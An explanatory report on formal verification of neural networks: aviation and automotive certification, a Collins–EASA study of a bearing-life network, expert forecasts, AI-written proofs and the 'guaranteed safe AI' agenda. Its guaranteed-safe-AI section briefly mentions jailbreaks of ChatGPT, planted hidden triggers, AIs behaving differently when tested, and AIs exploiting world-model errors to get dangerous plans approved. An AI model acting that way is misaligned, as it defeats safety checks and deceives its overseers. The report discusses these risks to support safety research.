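EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper (second issue, 2024) on machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. The paper introduces "learning assurance", a counterpart to tracing requirements through to code in conventional software. Developers define the conditions in which the system should work (its operational design domain), show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. They then convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

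*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists the demands on the model itself: measurable bounds on how well it generalises, verification of its requirements against a formal specification, and evidence that it is stable and robust across the whole domain, including edge cases. Cofer's slides define these terms in ways that differ from machine learning usage. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training examples. Stability, which neural network researchers call local robustness, concerns small disturbances around those examples. Robustness, in aviation, concerns inputs near the edge of the operational domain.

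EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, although it says the concept paper is not definitive guidance. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are currently no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet the objectives.

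Binding rules are on the way. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act, which leaves most of aviation to EASA but obliges it to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, reports that a second proposal will link this generic framework to the existing aviation rules. That will take some work, since the rules listed in EASA's terms of reference include those on air taxis, aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

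EASA has also opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) still described it as "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors.

The joint committee's own standard, ARP6983 (SAE) or ED-324 (EUROCAE), is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE's list of deliverables had given the end of 2026. DATE's *Context and Challenges*, a 2026 conference keynote abstract, describes the standard as still in development. According to Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, developers must show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour, but the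 outline does not specify how.

### Cars, machinery and the AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It complements ISO 26262, the main standard on failures of a car's electronics, and asks manufacturers to argue, with evidence from methods they choose, that the system is safe. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels, but manufacturers can use other methods.

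For machinery and industrial control, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but other methods can establish the required safety properties. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A proof could help justify putting a small network in the second class. The document is a technical report and contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include them.

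ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the one text here that is actually about formal methods. It describes how to select and use them to assess a neural network's robustness, and it covers four kinds of property:

- stability, whether the output stays the same over a set of inputs
- sensitivity, how much the output varies
- relevance, which inputs affect the output most
- reachability, how the network behaves over many steps in an environment

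Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule refers to it.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without naming a method. Other provisions require developers to test these systems and document the results, but none requires a proof.

Harmonised European standards are meant to turn "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can check, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the duties. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027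 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys.

| Text | Applies to | Status | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | conventional aircraft software | in use since 2011 | allowed, in place of some tests and reviews |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | machine learning in aviation | interim guidance | allowed |
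| EASA NPA 2025-07 | AI in aviation | proposal | no binding duty yet |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | machine learning in aviation | draft | allowed in the 2023 outline |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | published 2024 | allowed |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | published 2024, successor in preparation | allowed |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | robustness of neural networks | published 2023, voluntary | the subject of the standard |
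| EU AI Act, Article 15 | high-risk AI systems | duties start in 2027 and 2028 | allowed |

None of these texts makes a proof a general condition for putting a neural network on the market.

### A network that predicts when a bearing will fail

Before a regulator that allows proofs as evidence can accept one, somebody has to work out which proof would support which objective. EASA and Collins Aerospace did this in a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023.

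The study's example is a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's summary, ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. A bad prediction could therefore waste money or leave a worn part in service, but the network does not control anything in flight.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini, Cofer and a colleague at Collins treat the network as a function f whose input x is a window of recent measurements. These include condition indicators, such as a measure of vibration, that change as the bearing wears.

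The first property is stability. If x* is a recorded window, no small change to its measurements should alter the estimate by much:

|xᵢ − xᵢ*| ≤ δᵢ for every measurement i implies |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the network predicts 300 hours for x*, and ε is 10 hours. A verifier looks for a window within the permitted changes that makes the network predict more than 310 hours or less than 290. Both are linear conditions on the output, the form verifiers accept.

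The second property is monotonicity. A bearing doesn't repair itself, so stronger signs of wear should not lengthen its predicted life. Kirov and colleagues apply this to the whole sequence of an indicator's values in the window. In simplified form, the verifier raises the sequence from x* to x and checks that the predicted life f does not increase, so f(x) ≤ f(x*). The version Collins supplied to VNN-COMP uses shifts of 5% to 20%, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

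Ideally both properties would hold around every possible window. Checking that directly would mean letting x* vary as well as x, which doubles the number of variables and makes the problem much harder. Kirov and colleagues instead checked the properties around points in the test data. They encoded each as linear constraints for an existing verifier (the paper cites NNV and Marabou) and combined two steps:

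1. Abstract interpretation bounds the network's output and proves the property where the bounds are tight enough.
2. Simulation searches for counterexamples, so that some of the properties without a proof get a definite answer too.

They report that their numerical results confirm that the approach works. Neither their abstract nor EASA's summary states what share of the properties they proved, so it is hard to judge how much of a real certification case this would cover. In a footnote, they leave to future work the question of how well the local properties approximate the global ones. This matters because EASA wants evidence across the whole operational domain, which proofs around test windows do not supply by themselves.

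### Which objectives the proofs served

According to EASA's summary, formal methods and supporting statistics helped verify data quality, stability, robustness, and compliance with intended behaviour. The data assessment was statistical. The stability proofs correspond directly to EASA's stability objective, and monotonicity falls under intended behaviour because it expresses something engineers know about bearings.

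EASA announced that the ForMuLA project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" for certification objectives. But the report's summary states that it recommends no specific methods or tools, and that these need further development before developers can use them on machine learning applications. EASA launched MLEAP, an EU research project, in May 2022. According to EASA, MLEAP took ForMuLA as an input and examined air traffic speech recognition, drone collision avoidance and maintenance inspection from images. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* gives its purpose as recommending methods and tools for the requirements on machine-learned components.

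Collins had a commercial reason to take part. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. That is a reason for caution about the claim that proofs are an efficient way to comply, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

The network has also been used as a benchmark. Its VNN-COMP version consists of three convolutional networks of different sizes, and Ladner and colleagues still included it in 2026. It seems relatively accessible, since Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks attempted in 2025 by the tools CORA and nnenum, which skipped many of the others.

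A separate study in Cofer's slides shows more clearly what engineers can learn from verification, even when certifiers don't require a proof. He and two colleagues used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that an aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as they had hoped, but does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

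### Has anyone certified a product this way?

No public record shows that an authority has certified a product based on formal proofs about its neural network. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described EASA and FAA requirements as being for "future certification". The ForMuLA study did not end in an approval.

Manufacturers rarely publish their certification files, so such evidence may exist even though there are no public examples. EASA's special conditions also mean that projects are under way, and some may include it.

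### Will regulation drive adoption?

People who expect regulation to create demand for proofs can cite the evidence that aviation authorities ask for. Tests can measure how often a neural network is right, but authorities also want evidence that it has no unintended behaviour. Tracing and structural coverage supplied much of that evidence for conventional software, but neither helps with neural networks. DATE's keynote abstract predicts that formal methods "will play a large role" in meeting the objectives of the new joint standard. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), in a paper led by Airbus, go further, reading EASA's guidance as "advocating" formal methods as a means of compliance. ForMuLA declines to recommend specific methods, which suggests that this reading is too strong.

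Random testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. Authorities expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years on one aircraft. Authorities have never required that much testing for conventional software. They accept requirements, reviews, tests and evidence of a disciplined process, and they could do the same for neural networks.

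*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification instead of formal verification, which it says becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires full access to the network's weights. The size limit is out of date as a general rule, since VNN-COMP's tools have proved local robustness for the far larger VGG-16. The need for weights is a serious obstacle for a company that builds a product on somebody else's model and can only send it queries, but it matters less in aviation, where the manufacturer usually has the weights.

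For unimportant functions, testing will probably be enough. Cofer suggested that at level D, where failures have only minor effects, an authority could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, perhaps with some information about its data and design. He thought a network could be approved even for level A if it had a few well-defined numerical inputs and no images. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, which Cofer suggested doing through formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data.

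The third option, exhaustive testing, competes most directly with proofs because it covers many of the small networks that are also easiest to verify. A network with five inputs, each divided into 100 levels, has 10¹⁰ combinations, which a computer testing a million per second can finish in under three hours. With 20 inputs and only ten levels each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and the same computer would need about three million years.

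Even a dense grid leaves gaps between its points, and a little mathematics can close them. Suppose a network has one input, engineers test it every 0.1 units, and its error at each tested point is at most 0.1. No input is then more than 0.05 from a tested one. If the true quantity changes by at most 2 per unit and the network's output by at most 3, the error anywhere is at most

0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.05 = 0.35.

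A verifier can supply the 3, but engineers who understand the physics have to supply the 2. Collins is working on guarantees of this kind. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method for bounding generalisation error with mathematical certainty, whereas the usual bounds hold only with some statistical confidence. So testing and proof are less sharply opposed than the dispute suggests.

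Proofs look most useful where a failure would be serious and the network has too many inputs to test exhaustively but few enough for a verifier to handle. Networks that process camera images have too many. Cofer expected complex vision networks to remain a problem wherever aviation requires the highest levels of assurance, and a regulator that required proofs for them today would in effect be banning them. A verifier would also have to be trustworthy enough to serve as a certification tool, and the wrong answers in VNN-COMP put that in some doubt.

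DO-333 is a partial precedent. Since 2011 it has given manufacturers credit for proofs about conventional software, which is much easier to verify. Some have used it, but testing remains the usual choice, so allowing proofs is evidently not enough to create much demand for them. The new texts could have a larger effect because they call for evidence about networks that ordinary coverage measurements can't provide, though developers may be able to supply that evidence without formal methods. NASA (2024) includes formal methods in a broader collection of evidence for machine-learned components. They are also one of eight entries in Cofer's own "toolbox", along with runtime monitors, which may be easier to certify than the networks they supervise.

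## What do researchers expect next, and where do they disagree?

Nearly half the formal methods experts who answered a 2020 survey thought poor integration with certification was keeping industry from using their methods. One wrote that the only "game changer" in sight would be for regulators to demand guarantees that only formal methods could provide. The biggest change since then has instead come from language models that write proofs.

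### Expectations in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) collected answers from 130 of the 170 people invited. Three had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The organisers chose people who had built their reputations in the field, so the answers probably lean towards optimism.

Nine in ten expected formal methods to spread more widely in industry, but they disagreed about who would use them. About 42% expected a large number of ordinary software engineers, and 44% expected a small number of skilled experts. Some expected both, with engineers running automatic checks inside their usual tools and specialists doing the modelling and the harder proofs.

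One question was whether AI or quantum computing would eventually replace formal methods. About 93% of respondents answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and many commented that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other. Their prediction has held up well so far, since the AI provers of 2026 depend on proof checkers.

The experts were much less sure about timing. Asked when they expected a major breakthrough, 44 said they did not really expect one, and 38 gave no opinion. The rest were split, with 16 saying within 5 years, 23 within 10 years, and 9 within 25 years. If AI-written proofs count as the breakthrough, those who said 10 years came closest, though the survey did not record which breakthrough each person had in mind.

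From a list of obstacles, respondents most often chose engineers' lack of training (72%), the limitations of academic tools (67%) and a poor fit with how industry designs products (67%). Only 27% chose high cost with no obvious immediate benefit. An AI that writes proofs could make up for some of the missing training, but it would not by itself make managers aware of formal methods, and 58% chose managers' lack of awareness as an obstacle.

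### Will verification become mainstream?

Kleppmann put far more weight on cost in his blog post of 8 December 2025. His example was seL4, where 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day for every line of code. For most systems, he argued, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, for three reasons:

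1. It is about to become vastly cheaper.
2. AI-generated code needs it, so that people can skip reviewing the code themselves.
3. Its precision makes up for the unreliability of language models.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the first claim. AlphaProof Code took four weeks to do work that DeepMind thought would otherwise take years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) used coding agents to move CompCert, the verified C compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original reportedly took six years, but the agents had its proofs to follow, so the comparison overstates the speedup. The agents still faced a difficulty that affects any large proof. Agents save time by working in parallel, but a change to one shared definition can affect many of the proofs that depend on it.

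*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement in which Harmonic, a company that sells AI provers, claimed a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark. Such a score is weak evidence about what it would cost an ordinary company to verify its software and keep the proofs up to date.

Cheaper proofs may also not be enough, because, as Kleppmann noted, users bear much of the cost of bugs. Suppose a proof of a 10,000-line program costs £250 per line, or £2.5 million in total, and would prevent £200,000 of damage. It is not worth buying. If it were a hundred times cheaper, it would cost £25,000, far less than the damage it prevents. But if customers suffer 90% of that damage, the developer would save only £20,000 and still have no financial reason to buy the proof. Changing that would take legal liability, regulation or customers who insist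 on proofs.

Kleppmann's second claim starts from the real problem that people cannot carefully review code as fast as AI can write it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But proof is only one alternative to human review. VNN-COMP's organisers checked the answers of Vibecheck, the verifier that Claude Code helped write, and did not require a proof of its code. Formal methods can also improve testing. In the 2020 survey, 78% of respondents thought formal methods were likely to be most useful for generating test cases, compared with 45% for certifying finished code.

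Kleppmann overstated the third claim. He described the proof checker as a small, verified program that made it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted, but less than eight months later, Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He also thought the risk of letting AI translate between English and formal specifications was manageable. Others are more worried. Hansen, for example, warns in the 2026 preprint *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, cited in *ProofStudio* (2026), that checking an AI's Lean translation does not guarantee that the original proof in ordinary language is correct.

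Kleppmann expected verification to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future", which is too vague to test. He suspected that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology, much as the 2020 survey suggests. By late 2026, the best-documented successes were still in cryptography, compilers and other software where a bug can do unusual harm. According to *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, the heavier methods are still not widespread, but lighter ones have entered ordinary practice under other names. If that continues, verification could become common without most programmers calling it that.

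### Proofs that others can reuse

Proofs would also take less work if projects could reuse existing ones. For example, a program that looks up names quickly may need an alphabetical list. If a library already contains a proof that its sorting function returns the same names in alphabetical order, the lookup program's proof can rely on that guarantee without examining the sorting code. The library's developers can later replace the function with a faster one, and the lookup proof remains valid as long as the new function meets the same guarantee.

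In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose a shared Lean library for computer science. They want it to support large verified systems, whether people or AI write the proofs. Their model is Mathlib, the mathematics library that helped make Lean popular with mathematicians and provided material for training AI. They acknowledge that Lean's stock of computer science knowledge was "quite limited" in February 2026.

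Contributors to a library also need to agree on definitions. If two teams define a network connection differently, proofs about one do not apply to the other until someone proves that the definitions match. Building CSLib is therefore partly a coordination problem, which faster provers will not solve.

### Plans for verifying the networks themselves

Contracts like these work best for conventional software, which people divide into parts with separate jobs. Researchers who verify neural networks have had to plan other approaches.

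VNN-COMP's organisers have the most immediate plans. Ladner and colleagues plan to move the competition entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027. They also want teams to test tools on their own servers, because running more tools on more benchmarks has made renting computers expensive. They have released their evaluation platform so that teams can do this. They have not set a date for requiring checkable proofs.

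The networks in the VNN-COMP competition are still far smaller than the AI systems that worry most people. Dolcetti and colleagues complained in October 2025 that "verified models are not real models", contrasting VNN-COMP networks of up to a few million parameters with language models that can have hundreds of billions. They overlooked VGG-16, which has 138 million, but the gap is still more than a thousandfold. They argued that the effort of verification should not put people off, since a model needs verifying again only if it changes. That is true of a property that covers every input, but local robustness needs a new proof for each new input.

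Singh and Chawla made the broader case for formal methods at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They called these methods the "principled foundation" of safe AI and argued that they justify more trust than benchmarks or the search for bugs. Singh and Chawla were arguing about what researchers should work on, and did not predict when formal methods will succeed with large models.

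A four-day meeting in Shonan, Japan, in March 2026 produced a more detailed agenda. Zheng and colleagues report that its 23 participants separated tasks that are feasible soon from "grand challenges". The early tasks include translating code with evidence that its meaning has not changed, and verifying guardrail models, which are small networks that filter the inputs or outputs of a larger one. Planners for robots and vehicles would come next, along with scientific models that must satisfy physical laws, followed by systems built on large models within narrow domains. The participants favoured tasks where someone can define a correct output formally and check it independently, and they treated the full verification of general-purpose models as a distant goal.

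Code translation is probably furthest ahead, judging by the zlib and CompCert projects. The proofs about safeNLP's small classifiers are an early step toward verifying guardrail models.

At the same meeting, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, a VNN-COMP organiser, gave a talk called "Let's Verify ChatGPT". He suggested starting with small, fully open language models such as SmolLM2-135M, which has about as many parameters as VGG-16. The task is harder than the similar size suggests, since α,β-CROWN struggled with much smaller transformers. Zheng and colleagues say progress also requires, among other things, a measure of when two texts mean the same thing.

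Johnson also thinks that AI will soon design whole machines. He called program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, "effectively a solved problem", and said that a single engineer with AI agents could plausibly prototype a simple quadcopter, including its mechanical design, circuits and software. He asked how a government agency could assure an AI-designed machine. The agents work well wherever a simulation or other test can detect their mistakes. A buyer would need to know whether those tests cover the dangers the machine will meet, so easier design could increase the demand for independent verification.

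### Guaranteed safe AI

Few proposals ask more of verification than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by 17 researchers, including Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees. An AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid can illustrate the three parts they need:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the grid and everything else that matters to safety.
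- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might limit the chance that the AI causes a blackout to one in a million per year.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can audit.

The strongest guarantee would be a proof that covers every input. The paper also accepts a sound upper limit on the probability of harm or, if none is available, an estimate of that limit that becomes exact only as computing time grows. An unfinished estimate could be too low, so it would not meet the usual standard of formal verification.

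World models have to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 0.1% in normal weather and 2% in a storm. If forecasters give a storm a 10% chance, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which every possibility has a probability. If nobody can justify a probability for the storm, the uncertainty is Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A cautious guarantee must then use the worst case, 2%. A world model that treated all uncertainty as Knightian would be safer to rely on, but it might rule out almost every useful action.

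The paper argues against relying on tests because they can miss dangerous behaviour even when testers are thorough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is computationally hard to find, or an AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The paper compares today's AI to the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later helped cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports developing a similar theory for AI, but researchers cannot measure how a large model will behave in new situations the way bridge builders could measure the strength of steel.

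### ARIA changes its plans

The British government is funding work on these ideas through ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. ARIA originally divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and real-world applications. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework whose safety people could verify.

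In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine learning phase, which was due to begin in early 2026. It had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the work, and it moved that money to the tools. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. He expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway.

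That judgement looks sound for proof writing, given what general-purpose models achieved in 2026. But faster progress undermined the programme's original purpose. ARIA had hoped that developers might not release the riskiest AI openly, but it now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, also judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects finish.

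In one of these projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified where a safeguarded AI might help. ARIA also funded six teams to study how society should set acceptable risks and govern the technology.

Most of the effort now goes into tools for large numbers of AI agents. Ammann wants to replace ordinary proof files with a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check. Agents could work on separate copies, merge their results, and add facts without rechecking everything. This could ease the problem that slowed the CompCert agents. She also wants a common mathematical language for software, physical machines and neural networks, which she compares to the relational model behind modern databases.

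ARIA has produced fewer finished applications so far. In September 2026 it opened a rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will try to break their software. As of mid-November, ARIA had not announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call that closed in July. It had also not presented a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee it originally set out to demonstrate.

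### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, among them Andrew Dickson, doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough. A little probability shows why this matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most p if the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is q. Then

chance of harm ≤ p + q.

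Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing if the model of it is accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The proof then guarantees only that the overall chance of failure is at most about 1%, and improving the proof would barely lower that figure. No proof about the model can establish how likely the model is to be wrong, so engineers have to estimate this from experiments and experience, including the kind of testing that the proof was supposed to improve on.

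The problem gets worse as the specification gets broader. Researchers could write the braking car's dynamics in one line, and the camera was the doubtful part. A proof that an AI adviser never causes anyone harm would need a model that covers medicine, human psychology and whatever else the advice might affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself requires the model to include every potential effect relevant to the specification.

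A capable AI may also find the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 dangerous plans. It would probably reject a dangerous plan picked at random, but an AI that generates 5,000 of them while searching for a high score would get about five approved. This can happen even if the AI has no bad intentions, since a plan can score well precisely because the model leaves out its harmful effects.

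One answer from supporters is that a world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities, not predict it exactly. For example, engineers who do not know how well a car's brakes work can allow for anything from half to full strength. Allowing a wider range lowers q, but it makes proofs harder and forces the car to drive more cautiously. It can also cause the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues warned about in 2016.

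Ammann proposes watching for mistakes during operation as well. A monitor would compare sensor readings with what the model allows, and hand control to a simpler backup if the two don't match. This works if the sensors can detect the problem while the backup still has time to act, but it would help little if the first sign of the problem were the harm itself.

The supporters' best point is that testing also depends on modelling assumptions. A million safe miles on dry roads are evidence about icy roads only if we assume the two are similar enough. With a formal model, researchers at least write such assumptions down, so others can challenge them. But the assumptions may still be false, and a precise figure such as one in a million may give people more confidence than the model justifies.

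Researchers disagree much less about software. People design processors and document what each instruction should do, so a model of a computer can be far more accurate than a model of a patient or an economy. That makes cybersecurity a sensible place for ARIA to begin, but it also means success there would not settle the dispute with Dickson. Better evidence would be a physical system that runs for years with a failure rate below the maximum its developers guaranteed.

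Ammann also leaves open how far the programme can rely on AI. A checker can reject an agent's faulty proofs, but the agents will also help write the models and specifications, where mistakes are harder to catch. She says the programme's gains from AI will depend on how reliable and well aligned the agents are.

### Expectations and results

The table separates forecasts from proposals, plans and a seller's claim.

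| Who and when | Kind | Expectation or aim | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garavel and colleagues' respondents, 2020 | forecast | 90% expect wider use in industry | notable projects at large companies, no industry-wide figure |
| The same | forecast | 93% expect that AI and similar technologies will not replace formal methods | correct so far |
| The same | forecast | 30% expect a major breakthrough within ten years | AI-written proofs arguably qualify |
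| Kleppmann, 2025 | forecast | verification becomes cheap, then mainstream | much cheaper in some projects, not yet mainstream |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024 | research proposal | quantitative guarantees for AI systems | not achieved for general-purpose AI |
| Singh and Chawla, 2025 | research proposal | formal methods as the foundation of safe AI | large models still out of reach |
| Dolcetti and colleagues, 2025 | research proposal | more realistic models, mandatory guarantees | no general requirement for proofs |
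| Barrett and colleagues, 2026 | research proposal | a shared library for verified software | at an early stage |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | research proposal | start with narrow tasks, leave general-purpose models for later | most progress in code translation |
| ARIA, 2024 | programme plan | useful AI under guarantees, agreement on gatekeepers | machine learning phase cancelled, agreement judged less likely |
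| Ammann, 2026 | programme plan | tools for AI agents and verified applications by the end of 2027 | tools in development, cybersecurity awards pending |
| Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | organisers' plan | full move to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027 | all regular benchmarks available in the new format |
| Harmonic, 2025 | seller's claim | 96.8% on a code verification benchmark | weak evidence about everyday software |
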